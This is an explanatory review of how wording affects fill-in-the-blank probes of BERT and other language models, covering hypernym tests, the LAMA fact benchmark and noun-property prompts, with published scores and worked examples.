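# Prompt sensitivity in masked-language-model probing and the robustness of semantic probing benchmarks

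## How a fill-in-the-blank prompt tests what a model knows

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict missing words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. Because the model has already learned to fill gaps, researchers can test it without further training. They write a sentence like "A robin is a [MASK]", where [MASK] marks the gap, and look at which words the model rates as likely. If "bird" ranks first, they take this as evidence that the model has learned what a robin is. This method is usually called prompting, or prompt-based probing. Its main weakness is that small changes to the sentence often change the model's top prediction.

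### From training to test

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of rarer ones. The training program picked 15% of the tokens in the text at random. It replaced 80% of these with the mask symbol, swapped 10% for a random token and left 10% unchanged, and BERT had to recover the original each time. The program did not mask every chosen token because the mask symbol does not appear in the texts that users give the model when they later adapt it to other tasks. Devlin and colleagues note the resemblance to the cloze task of 1953, in which people fill the gaps in a text.

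To turn this into a test, a researcher starts from a template, here "A(n) x is a [MASK]", and puts the target word "robin" in place of x. The result is the prompt. The network reads it and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at the position of the gap. A standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The token with the highest probability is the model's answer, and the researcher compares it with the gold answer, "bird". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, write the step as

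ŷ = argmax P(y′ | x, t), taken over all y′ in V

where x is the target word, t the template and V the vocabulary. In words, ŷ is the candidate y′ to which the model gives the highest probability, given that target word in that template. Jiang and colleagues say that a model has knowledge of a fact if ŷ matches the gold answer. This is a working definition of knowledge, and the template t sits inside it.

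### Why not read the model's internal vectors?

BERT represents each token it reads as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An older kind of test works directly on these vectors. A researcher trains a second model, called a probing classifier, to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the classifier does well, researchers usually conclude that the vectors contain that information.

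But the classifier may have learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag in place of its part of speech, so that a classifier could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. On vectors from ELMo, another language model of the time, a classifier with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear classifier did almost as well on the real task (97.2%) but much worse on the random one (71.2%). A researcher can therefore learn little about the vectors from high accuracy alone.

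In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random model, so even that score depends partly on the vectors. The researcher still has to interpret two sets of learned numbers, one in the model and one in the classifier. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* that this leads to circular interpretations. Belinkov also warns that a classifier may find information the model never uses.

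A prompt avoids most of these problems. It adds no parameters, it uses the task the model was trained to do, and anything it detects has at least reached the model's output. But the result depends on how someone worded the prompt. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), who surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology*, warn that different probing methods can lead to contradictory conclusions and that a single test is not enough, which applies to prompts too.

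### Word meaning: Ettinger's eighteen nouns

Most work with prompts has studied either word meaning or facts. Ettinger (2020) began the work on word meaning in *What BERT Is Not*, with a test of hypernyms (category words, such as "bird" for "robin"). The test used 18 nouns from nine categories (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable), taken from a 1983 psycholinguistic experiment. Ettinger put a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker after each gap to discourage BERT from starting a longer phrase there.

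The gold answer was among BERT's five most probable words for all 18 nouns. It was the most probable word for seven nouns (38.9%) in BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, and for eight (44.4%) in BERT-large. In every other case the model repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but not the intended answer. For "A robin is a [MASK]", BERT-large's five most probable words were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon".

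Ettinger interpreted the results as showing an impressive ability to link nouns with their categories. That seems fair for these items, but with only 18 nouns, changing one answer moves the score by more than five percentage points. The same predictions also score either about 40% or 100%, depending on the scoring method.

The usual measures make the choice explicit. Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of prompts whose gold answer is among the k most probable words, so P@1 counts only the top word. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit: each prompt scores 1 divided by the rank of its gold answer, and MRR is the average. Suppose a model produced these ranks (the numbers are invented):

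| Target word | Gold answer | Rank of gold answer | 1 / rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| trout | fish | 1 | 1.00 |
| robin | bird | 2 | 0.50 |
| hammer | tool | 4 | 0.25 |
| oak | tree | 10 | 0.10 |

P@1 is 25%, P@5 is 75% and MRR is 0.46. If a new wording moves "fish" from first place to second and changes nothing else, P@1 falls to zero, MRR falls to 0.34 and P@5 stays at 75%. So how sensitive a model looks to wording depends partly on the measure.

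### Which words may compete

The candidate set matters at least as much. Ettinger used an open set, which included every word in BERT's vocabulary. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, retested the same 18 nouns with an open set and with a set restricted to the nine category names. With the open set, the top words for "A robin is a [MASK]" were "robin", "bird" and "pigeon", which counts as a miss at P@1. With the restricted set, they were "bird", "flower" and "tree", which counts as a hit. Over all 18 nouns, restricting the set raised P@1 from 38.9% to 100%.

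Restricting the choice to nine category names removes the empty repetitions, but it also makes the test easy. Ravichander and colleagues tried picking, for each noun, the category name with the most similar vector in word2vec or GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Without using any sentence, this got 83.3% right with word2vec and 88.9% with GloVe. A perfect score on this test is therefore weaker evidence about BERT than it looks, since a rough sense of which words belong together is enough to get most answers right.

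Factual tests have another reason to restrict the candidate answers. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, note that a model may fill "Showtime originally aired on [MASK]" with "tv", which is sensible but does not name a channel. They therefore allow only words that are gold answers for some item of the same relation. They accept that this makes the task easier, but argue that a model that contradicts itself even here would do so more often with unrestricted candidates.

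### Facts: the LAMA benchmark

The second line of work began when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA ("language model analysis") to test how many facts a model can supply without further training. A fact is usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The prompt contains the subject, and the model fills in the object.

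LAMA draws on four sources. The largest, T-REx, supplies about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, spread over 41 relations. Google-RE adds about 5,500 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. For each relation in these two sources, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". The common-sense items come from ConceptNet and use existing sentences with the object masked. The last 305 items are quiz-like questions that Petroni and colleagues reworded as statements with a gap.

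All gold answers are single tokens. Each gap in BERT's input holds exactly one token, so for a longer answer the tester would have to decide how many gaps to provide and how to combine the probabilities. Petroni and colleagues did not want such choices to obscure the knowledge they were measuring. The restriction excludes any fact whose object BERT splits into several tokens. They also had each model choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, the ones shared by all the tested models' vocabularies, because a larger vocabulary makes it harder for the gold answer to rank first.

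On T-REx, BERT-large reached a P@1 of 32.3% and BERT-base 31.1%. BERT-large's score varied widely by type of relation, from 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as that between capitals and countries, to 24.3% on many-to-many relations, where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. The score also depends on the measure. For BERT with the handwritten templates, *AutoPrompt* (2020), which proposes a way of generating prompts automatically, reports a P@1 of 31.1%, a P@10 of 59.5% and an MRR of 40.3 on a scale of 100.

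Some of the answers scored as wrong are hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge. For "English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first and the gold answer, "dog", third. For Gordon Scholes's political party, it ranked "Labour" first, but the gold answer is "Labor".

Petroni and colleagues knew that the choice of template affected the results, and for some relations they found alternatives that worked better and others that worked worse. They argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and compared it to a conventional database, which returns nothing if the user types the wrong name for a relation, even if it contains the fact. This explains how a model can fail on a fact it knows, but a model can also be right by luck. Jiang and colleagues calculated that always giving the most common object of each relation would score 22.0% on T-REx. In the relation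 for native languages, for instance, more than half of the gold answers are "French". When they averaged over distinct answers, so that "French" counted only once, this strategy fell to 2.2% while BERT-base still reached 22.8%. BERT-base's predictions clearly reflect more than the most common answer, but its score still includes some lucky guesses, so calling it a lower bound is too generous.

### When a different answer is a fault

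Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer or score when the wording changes and the question stays the same. It can be hard to decide whether two wordings ask the same question. Elazar and colleagues use what linguists call quasi-paraphrases, sentences that mean the same for practical purposes without being strictly equivalent, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on [MASK]" and "Seinfeld premiered on [MASK]". If a model fills the first blank with "NBC" and the second with "ABC", its answers contradict each other. Different answers can also both be right, as when one gives the city where someone was born and the other gives the country. Elazar and colleagues also distinguish consistency from correctness. A program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent, but on their data it is right 23% of the time.

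Other edits change the question, so the answer should change too. For example, *Birds can [MASK]* and *Birds cannot [MASK]* should not get the same word. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes a version of LAMA with a negation in every template, and Ettinger's hypernym test also includes negated sentences. A model that gives the same answer after negation fails such items, so stability is not always desirable.

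Some prompt changes fall between a paraphrase and a new question. When Ettinger changed "A hammer is a [MASK]" to "A hammer is an [MASK]", BERT-large's top words went from "hammer" and "tool" to "object" and "instrument". The new article rules out "tool" grammatically, so it would be odd to count the change against the model. Making a prompt plural is closer to a paraphrase. The correct answer to "Robins are [MASK]" is still the category of robins, and only its form changes, from "bird" to "birds". Ravichander and colleagues treat the singular and plural prompts as the same question, and they built a larger hypernym test, with 576 target words, partly to see whether BERT would answer both the same way.

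## How wording changes the category a model names

To build their larger test, Ravichander and colleagues took the nine categories from Ettinger's experiment and looked up more members of each in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by category. They kept only common nouns with a single listed sense, which rules out words like "crane" that name both a bird and a machine. This left 576 target words. Each has a singular prompt ("A robin is a [MASK]") and a plural one ("robins are [MASK]"), and BERT passes if it ranks the right category first among the nine, which are made plural for the plural prompts.

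### The same noun in the singular and the plural

BERT did worse on the larger set of nouns even with the original wording. With an open candidate set, P@1 fell from 38.9% on the original 18 nouns to 23.1% on the 576, and P@5 fell from 100% to 49.0%. The original nouns were familiar, while the larger set includes words like "imaret" and "bedbug".

Ravichander and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 wrong answers. Seven were true categories outside the nine, and five repeated the target word ("A yacht is a yacht"). Fifteen were very general, such as "An imaret is a noun". Six were a piece of the target word, such as "A penknife is a pen", though such a piece is often a correct category, as with "boat" for a steamboat. The other 17 had no clear explanation, but three were "horse" and two were "dog", which may be words that BERT tends to produce when a prompt is unfamiliar.

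With only the nine categories as candidates, the scores were as follows (in %):

| Test | 18 nouns | 576 nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Singular prompt | 100 | 67.5 |
| Plural prompt | 77.8 | 44.1 |
| Both singular and plural | 77.8 | 36.6 |
| Blank in a natural sentence | 66.7 | 73.7 (186 nouns only) |
| All three | 50.0 | 33.3 (186 nouns only) |

On the small set, BERT got every singular prompt right and missed four plural ones. For "cars are [MASK]" it ranked "trees" first, ahead of "vehicles" and "fish". For "robins are [MASK]" it ranked "flowers" ahead of "birds". On the large set, accuracy was more than 23 percentage points lower with plural prompts. The noun "aircraft" looks the same in the singular and plural, but BERT put it with vehicles in the singular prompt and with fish in the plural one, so a change in the target word cannot be the reason.

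BERT got 36.6% of words right on both prompts. If success on the singular were unrelated to success on the plural, this share would be the product of the two scores, 0.675 × 0.441, or about 30%. The share could be at most 44.1%, if BERT also got the singular right for every word it got right in the plural. The actual figure is about halfway between these two values.

BERT was right on 211 words in both forms, 178 only in the singular, 43 only in the plural, and 144 in neither. A correct answer in the singular only weakly predicts a correct answer in the plural. BERT was right in the plural on 54% of the 389 words it got right in the singular, and on 23% of the 187 it got wrong in the singular.

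Even this modest agreement may not come from knowledge of each word, because some words and categories are easier than others under any method, and that alone makes two sets of results overlap. The word-vector baselines, which use no sentence, show how large such an overlap can be. Ravichander and colleagues also ran BERT on the target word followed directly by the blank, as in "robin [MASK]". The table gives their results on the 576 words, with the share expected if successes were independent, calculated as above.

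| Method | Singular | Plural | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full prompt | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 29.8 |
| BERT, target word and blank only | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 | 12.2 |
| word2vec | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 | 33.1 |
| GloVe | 58.2 | 50.2 | 35.2 | 29.2 |

BERT did best on the singular, but word2vec beat it by more than ten points on the plural and by seven on the two combined. FastText, which builds its word vectors partly from pieces of words, scored only about 12%, below the 22.9% from always naming the most common category. GloVe and word2vec also lost six to eight points in the plural, although they use no template. So part of BERT's drop may come from the plural nouns and category names themselves rather than from the change in the sentence.

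Adding "is a" or "is an" to a singular prompt with no connecting words raised BERT's score by 37 points. Adding "are" to the plural version raised it by only about four, so the plural template hardly helps BERT pick a category.

### A blank in a natural sentence

The third test uses sentences from Wikipedia. Ravichander and colleagues found a suitable sentence for 186 of the 576 words and replaced the target word with a blank, so "A robin perches in its nest" became "A [MASK] perches in its nest". They chose sentences that fit the right category better than the other eight and that stay true when the category name replaces the target word. "The largest salmon caught in the lake was 150cm" fails the second condition, because someone may have caught a larger fish of another kind.

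BERT scored 73.7%, its best result on the large set, though on a smaller selection of words. Because the word "robin" is no longer in the input, a correct answer shows that BERT can infer a bird from the nest, which is a different ability from identifying a robin as a bird. The test is a useful check of whether BERT can use category names in ordinary text, but it is weak evidence about whether BERT gives the same answer to the same question. The 33.3% result for all three tests mixes the two abilities.

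### Does the plural prompt ask the same question?

A person choosing from nine category names would treat "A robin is a ..." and "robins are ..." as the same question. But BERT scores its whole vocabulary without being given the nine choices, and the researchers then look only at the scores for those nine words.

The choice between "is a" and "are" matters because the two templates allow different kinds of words. "Is a" needs a noun after it, and if a full stop follows the blank, that noun must fill the blank. After "are", an adjective fits just as well. For example, *BERTnesia* (2020) lists the LAMA common-sense item "Rocks are [MASK]", whose gold answer is "solid". *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) uses singular and plural templates to find out which adjectives BERT links with a noun.

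The two forms also differ in ordinary English. In 1973 the linguist John Lawler noticed that "Madrigals are popular" sounds fine and "A madrigal is popular" sounds odd, while "polyphonic" works in both, a contrast Krifka discusses in *Definitional Generics*. Lawler's explanation was that a singular subject with "a" suits definitions and is less natural with accidental properties. A singular prompt therefore points towards a definition, which usually starts with a category, while a plural prompt leaves more kinds of statement open.

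The singular prompt is also too easy because its article can help a model guess the answer. As Cao and colleagues point out, Ravichander and colleagues chose "a" or "an" to match the gold answer, as in "A moth is an [MASK]". Only "insect" begins with a vowel among the nine categories, so a model that follows the spelling rule can infer "insect" from "an" and rule it out after "a". The plural prompt has no article to provide this clue. This difference must account for some of the 23-point gap, though the published scores do not show how much.

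These objections weaken the comparison but don't fully explain it. If BERT assigns most of the probability after "cars are" to adjectives, every noun will get a low probability, but that does not explain why "trees" should get a higher one than "vehicles". Comparing two plain word vectors is enough to avoid many of these mistakes. Whatever BERT has learned about cars, it did not affect this choice as one would expect if the model had a general grasp of the category.

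A fairer test would use a plural template that requires a noun, such as "robins and other [MASK]", so that only the grammatical number changed. Ravichander and colleagues did not try one. The next study of the question avoided plurals because BERT splits many plural category names into several tokens, and a single [MASK] can be filled by only one token.

### The same words in different templates

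In that study, *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (2021), Hanna and Mareček kept the target words fixed and changed the template. Their 863 words belong to 25 categories and come from a 1969 experiment in which people listed members of each category, so most are everyday words. They used BERT-base with an open candidate set. In the table, x is the target word and x′ is another member of the same category.

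| Template | P@1 | P@1, no repeats | WordNet P@1 | WordNet P@1, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(n) x is a [MASK]. | 30.3 | 38.7 | 36.2 | 46.6 |
| A(n) x is a type of [MASK]. | 16.2 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 43.0 |
| a [MASK], such as a(n) x | 48.3 | 50.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| My favorite [MASK] is a(n) x. | 35.7 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Handwritten context, then "A(n) x is a [MASK]." | 42.5 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 48.2 |
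| Context from a text collection, then the same | 29.7 | 33.6 | 33.0 | 40.3 |
| A(n) x is a [MASK]. So is a(n) x′. | 51.7 | 57.4 | 54.1 | 61.5 |
| Average of three templates | 29.8 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The "no repeats" columns exclude the target word from BERT's ranking, so "An apple is an apple" no longer ranks above other answers. The WordNet columns count the gold answer as correct, along with any category that WordNet places above the target word, so both "tree" and "plant" are right for "oak".

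In the first column, "such as" produces three times as many gold answers as "is a type of" on the same words. The low score for "is a type of" is surprising, since it states the relation most explicitly. The score is low in large part because BERT often answers with the target word itself. Deleting these repeats nearly doubles the score, from 16.2% to 31.4%, and accepting WordNet's categories as well raises it to 43.0%.

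The same changes help "such as" much less, so the gap between these two templates, the best and worst of the four simple ones, shrinks from 32 points in the first column to 19 without repeats and to under 15 in the last column. More than half of the apparent effect of wording on BERT's knowledge is therefore an effect on which true answer it gives first.

"Such as" also scores higher than "is a" on mean reciprocal rank, with 50.4 against 44.4 on a scale of 100. Hanna and Mareček counted only the top five answers and gave zero for anything lower. The gap is six points, compared with 18 at P@1, because with "is a" the gold answer often ranks just below the top.

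The WordNet columns also have faults. For example, WordNet does not list "boat" above "yacht", so Hanna and Mareček accept the gold answers as well. Single gold answers are also a problem. "Orange" appears twice in the data, once with the answer "fruit" and once with "color". Cao and colleagues note that BERT can rank only one word first, so it can get at most one of the two right.

### Adding context or a second example

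Adding a second category member, here called an anchor, can clarify which meaning is intended. "Orange" alone could be a fruit or a colour, but "orange" with "purple" is a colour. The anchor template raised P@1 from 30.3% to 51.7%. It scored highest in every column of the table except WordNet P@1 with repeats allowed, where "such as" scored slightly higher.

The anchor makes the question clearer, but it also makes it easier by supplying information, so the improvement does not by itself show that BERT had already learned these categories. Hanna and Mareček drew the anchor from the list of words that share the gold answer, so the prompt indicates that the two words belong together. If BERT has learned that a sparrow is a bird, it can complete "A robin is a [MASK]. So is a sparrow." without having learned anything about robins. An anchor chosen automatically, without the list, still gave 41.2%.

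The handwritten contexts have the same weakness. The prompt for flowers, for example, began "A(n) x smells nice." Hanna and Mareček tried not to give the category away, but admit that such sentences may contain clues. They also tried real sentences from a corpus labeled with the sense of each word. These should have been closer to BERT's training data and ruled out unwanted senses, but P@1 did not improve (29.7%). BERT often predicted a word that fit the topic of the sentence instead of naming a category.

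The last row of the table shows a prompt ensemble, which combines a model's predictions from several templates into one answer. Hanna and Mareček averaged the probabilities from the "type of" template and two versions of the plain one, with "a" and with "an" before the blank. They did this because their other templates with an article before the blank always used "a", which makes "animal" or "instrument" ungrammatical. In the average, the "a" version favours words that begin with a consonant, the "an" version favours words that begin with a vowel, and the "type of" template helps decide between them.

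With the ensemble, P@1 was roughly unchanged at 29.8%, but the WordNet score without repeats rose from 46.6% to 53.0%. BERT gave more true answers, many of which P@1 did not count because they were not the gold answer.

### How good are the best templates?

Automatic scoring misses many true answers, so Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the "such as" answers that had been counted as wrong. They judged 35 of them correct, including "felony" for "embezzlement", and estimated that the real P@1 was 66.4%. A sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of about five points either way. The same check on the "favorite" template gave an estimate of 76%, which would make it better than "such as" even though its automatically scored P@1 is almost 13 points lower.

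Some of those true answers are nearly uninformative. For medicines, the "favorite" template produced "thing", "subject" and "topic". The problem was worse on a second dataset of 1,500 words, many of them abstract nouns, names or technical terms. For 305 of these words, BERT's top answer with the "favorite" template was "word". With "such as", the word "few" was among the top 15 answers for 438 of the 1,500, probably because of phrases like "a few, such as Minneapolis". "Few" fits the sentence but is not a category. Resembling common English can therefore help a template score well, but it can also lead the model to give answers that aren't categories.

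By contrast, the most common answer to "type of" came first for only 37 words. This template produces the same answer less often across words, but BERT can still answer it wrongly. For "mauve", it suggested "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which may be mauve in colour but are not categories that mauve belongs to.

The templates also ranked differently on the second dataset. By mean reciprocal rank, "type of" did best (22.3), followed by "favorite" (14.0) and "such as" (12.7). By mean average precision, which accounts for how many of the top answers are right, "such as" still came first. All three templates beat the earlier systems that had no training examples for the task, so BERT had useful information about categories.

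The ranking of templates differed again in later studies. Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, used templates to arrange technical terms from fields such as food and science into hierarchies. They measured success with an F-score, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found. "Is a type of" scored 25.5 out of 100 and "is a" scored 7.4, the reverse of Hanna and Mareček's order at P@1. Dropping "of" from "is a type of" cut the score to 1.0.

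Tikhomirov and Loukachevitch (2024), in *Exploring Prompt-Based Methods for Zero-Shot Hypernym Prediction with Large Language Models*, tried 76 templates on generative models. With Llama 2, changing "x or some other y" to "x and some other y" lowered mean average precision on their main dataset from 0.70 to 0.61, and "x is a y" reached only 0.44. In general, the templates that worked best were the phrases that most reliably signal a category in ordinary text.

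Cao and colleagues tested seven templates on six models and counted any of several valid categories as correct. BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base (a later masked language model) did best with "is a subordinate type of", and RoBERTa-large with "is a type of". The generative models Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B did best with "is a" and "is a kind of". No single template worked best for all models, or even for one model on all datasets.

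### Is the knowledge missing or hidden?

The two main studies draw different lessons from BERT's mistakes. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a good score on a fill-in-the-blank test does not show systematic knowledge. They argue that if BERT had a general understanding that robins are birds, it should apply that understanding in the plural as well as the singular. Hanna and Mareček worry that simple prompts underestimate what BERT knows, and that a better prompt would reveal more.

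Their results partly support this worry. BERT finds the gold answer for 48.3% of the words with the "such as" template and 30.3% with "is a", even though "such as" adds no facts about the target word. BERT must therefore get at least 18% of the words wrong with "is a" but right with "such as". For many of these words, failing with "is a" is poor evidence that BERT lacks the relevant knowledge. Some of the correct answers may still be lucky guesses, and deleting repeats reduces the difference between the templates to under 12 percentage points.

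Besides the plural prompts, Ravichander and colleagues found other evidence against systematic knowledge. They trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to decide whether one word names a category that another belongs to, taking each word from a Wikipedia sentence. The classifier was right 92.8% of the time on new members of categories it had seen in training, but 58.5% of the time when the categories were also new. Guessing would give 50%, and ordinary word vectors gave 58.2%.

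This result does not depend on the choice of template, so the complaint about simple prompts does not apply. It suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise particular categories. It had not found a general "is a kind of" relation in BERT's vectors, but a different classifier, or one trained on more categories, might have.

Ravichander and colleagues also suggest that BERT may mostly be recalling phrases from its training data. It got 78.3% right on pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the form "[x] is a [y]", compared with 67.5% overall. It also did better on frequent words. The words it got right occur 5,098 times on Wikipedia on average, and those it got wrong 4,360 times.

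That is possible, but the evidence is indirect. Pairs that people write out in this form are probably easier for other reasons too, and the difference in frequency is small. In a counterexample from Hanna and Mareček, BERT sometimes fills "My favorite [MASK] is ..." with "crime", although "my favorite crime is" must be very rare in its training data. They see this as a sign of real learning, but conclude only that BERT has some knowledge of categories and that prompting alone cannot separate understanding from memory.

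Cao and colleagues gave human participants the same seven templates as the models and tested whether the spread of scores differed between templates. It did for all six models, but they did not find sufficient evidence that it did for people. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the researchers told them to answer with nouns, whereas BERT's only cue to the kind of answer wanted is the template.

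Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "know", which Ravichander and colleagues distinguish. Someone who uses BERT as a tool to extract categories for another program needs only one template that works, so it makes sense to search for the best one. Someone who asks whether BERT understands categories has to expect it to answer under any clear wording. The better templates show that BERT contains more information than the simplest prompt retrieves, but the spread of scores in Hanna and Mareček's table suggests that it cannot always use this information when needed.

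More recent work has tried to measure the two things separately. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven generative language models with versions of the same models further trained on images and text. One test asked about categories directly, as in "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" To pass an item, a model also had to reject four false categories, such as "vehicle". The two versions did about equally well in six of the seven pairs. In the other test, the models read a description of a scene and answered questions in which a category name replaced the original word, such as "animal" for "dog". The versions trained on images did better on this test in six of the seven pairs, although it contained no pictures.

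Qin and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the words and found little difference. They conclude that the extra training left category knowledge largely unchanged but made the models better at using it. These models are far larger than BERT and work differently, so the result doesn't show what BERT had learned about robins. It does show that two models can have similar knowledge of what belongs to a category but differ in how well they apply it, a possibility that a single fill-in-the-blank score cannot rule out. Category knowledge learned from text can also extend to images. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) reports that models could apply category names to images even when their training on images had left out the links between the two.

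## How wording changes the properties and relations a model retrieves

Either a noun or an adjective can follow "robins are", which makes the plural prompt a doubtful test of categories but an advantage for researchers who want to know what robins are like. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler tested BERT on the typical properties of 509 nouns and found that plural prompts mostly did better than singular ones.

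### Eleven templates for the same noun

The nouns come from a 2005 psychology study in which 725 people listed the features they thought important for various objects and living things. Apidianaki and Garí Soler kept the features that consist of a single adjective, such as "colourful" for a bouquet. These adjectives serve as the gold answers, and there are about three per noun, though 98 nouns have only one.

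Eight of the eleven templates are singular and plural versions of four wordings: "a balloon is [MASK]", and the same sentence with "is usually", "is generally" or "can be" in place of "is". The other three are plural only: "most balloons are [MASK]", "all balloons are [MASK]" and "some balloons are [MASK]". BERT could predict any word in its vocabulary, and its result for a noun counted as correct if at least one of the listed adjectives was among its most probable words.

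BERT's top prediction was rarely a listed adjective. When the top ten predictions counted, the best template differed between the two model sizes. BERT-large did best with "most balloons are [MASK]", which produced a listed adjective for 287 nouns (56.4%), and BERT-base did best with "balloons are usually [MASK]", which did so for 222 (43.6%).

For comparison, Apidianaki and Garí Soler ranked words by how often they come directly before the noun in Google's counts of word sequences, as in "red balloon". This baseline found a listed adjective for more nouns than BERT-large did with either "a [noun] is usually [MASK]" or "a [noun] can be [MASK]". Someone who had tried only those two templates would have concluded that BERT captures less about the properties of nouns than word counts do.

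The plural prompts did well even though BERT splits more than half of the plural nouns into several tokens, compared with 28% of the singular ones. BERT did slightly worse on split nouns in four of the eleven templates. Apidianaki and Garí Soler suspect that plural prompts work better because they are more natural English.

Some of the variation comes from differences in meaning between templates, so it doesn't count as prompt sensitivity. A model with perfect knowledge would complete "some balloons are [MASK]" and "all balloons are [MASK]" differently, because some balloons are red but not all are. BERT often completed "a balloon can be [MASK]" with past participles, which suit a sentence about what can happen to a balloon.

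Even the plain plural is vague about how many members of a category a statement covers. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, note that "insects have six legs" and "mosquitoes carry malaria" both sound right, although almost all insects have six legs and fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry malaria. Similarly, "Balloons are [MASK]" doesn't specify how many balloons the answer has to fit. The fairest comparisons are therefore between the singular and plural of one template, or between "usually" and "generally".

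### The same templates in other models

In *Visualizing the Obvious*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven templates on several models, using 50 nouns not among the 509. They ranked only the adjectives in the paper's own collection of properties, so the models could not lose points by answering with a participle or a noun. The table gives the percentage of each noun's listed adjectives that the model ranked in its top five. GPT-2 is a generative model, which predicts each word from the words before it.

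| Template | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| a balloon is | 8.9 | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| balloons are | 11.5 | 10.5 | 14.9 |
| a balloon is usually | 12.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| balloons are usually | 14.4 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| a balloon is generally | 14.3 | 17.7 | 18.7 |
| balloons are generally | 15.0 | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| a balloon can be | 12.4 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| balloons can be | 16.0 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
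| most balloons are | 16.7 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| all balloons are | 13.4 | 8.2 | 19.6 |
| some balloons are | 11.2 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

In all four matched pairs, BERT-large did better with the plural and RoBERTa-large did better with the singular. "All balloons are" was the worst template for RoBERTa-large and the second best for GPT-2-large. Plural prompts may be more natural English, but that cannot fully explain these results, because it should have helped RoBERTa-large too.

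With only 50 nouns, differences of a point or two mean little. But "most balloons are" ranked first for BERT-large on both sets of nouns, which suggests its advantage was not due to chance.

Even with the best template for each model, the models did not do much better than word counts. On the original 509 nouns, BERT-large ranked 29.4% of the listed adjectives in its top five, RoBERTa-large 30.2% and GPT-2-large 28.4%, while ranking adjectives by how often they occur next to the noun gave 31.5%. BERT-large beat the counts only on its first answer, which was a listed adjective for 27.3% of nouns, against 23.4% for the counts.

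Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a much larger generative model, with a prompt that asked for ten adjectives and gave a list for "kiwi" as an example. The list began with "tart", "acidic", "sweet", "juicy" and "smooth". GPT-3 gave these five adjectives in the same order for 20 different nouns. Most were fruits, but they included "cap" and "cape". For these nouns, the example seems to have influenced the answer more than the noun itself did.

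### True answers that count as wrong

When people list the features of a bomb or a butterfly, they do not include everything that is true of it. For "bomb", the gold list contains "lethal" but not "deadly", so "deadly" counts as wrong. For "butterfly", it contains "colourful", but BERT named five colours instead. BERT's accuracy rose when Apidianaki and Garí Soler also accepted WordNet synonyms.

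To check how much the lists leave out, two postgraduate linguists judged BERT-large's ten most probable words for 90 nouns in the "most balloons are" template. The table shows how many words each judge accepted.

| Words per noun | Total words | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both judges | In the gold list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 57 | 45 | 39 | 15 |
| 5 | 450 | 228 | 166 | 130 | 50 |
| 10 | 900 | 426 | 291 | 224 | 89 |

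Of BERT's 90 first answers, 15 match the gold list, while both judges accepted 39. At every cut-off, the number of answers that match the list is less than half the number that both judges accepted.

The judges often disagreed, so a longer list would not settle the matter. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the 900 words, but judges accepting words at random, each at their own usual rate, would agree on 51%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.39, which by convention counts as only fair agreement. It is often unclear whether an adjective names a property of a thing or a state it happens to be in, as with "inflated", "empty" and "lit", which were among BERT's answers for "all balloons are [MASK]".

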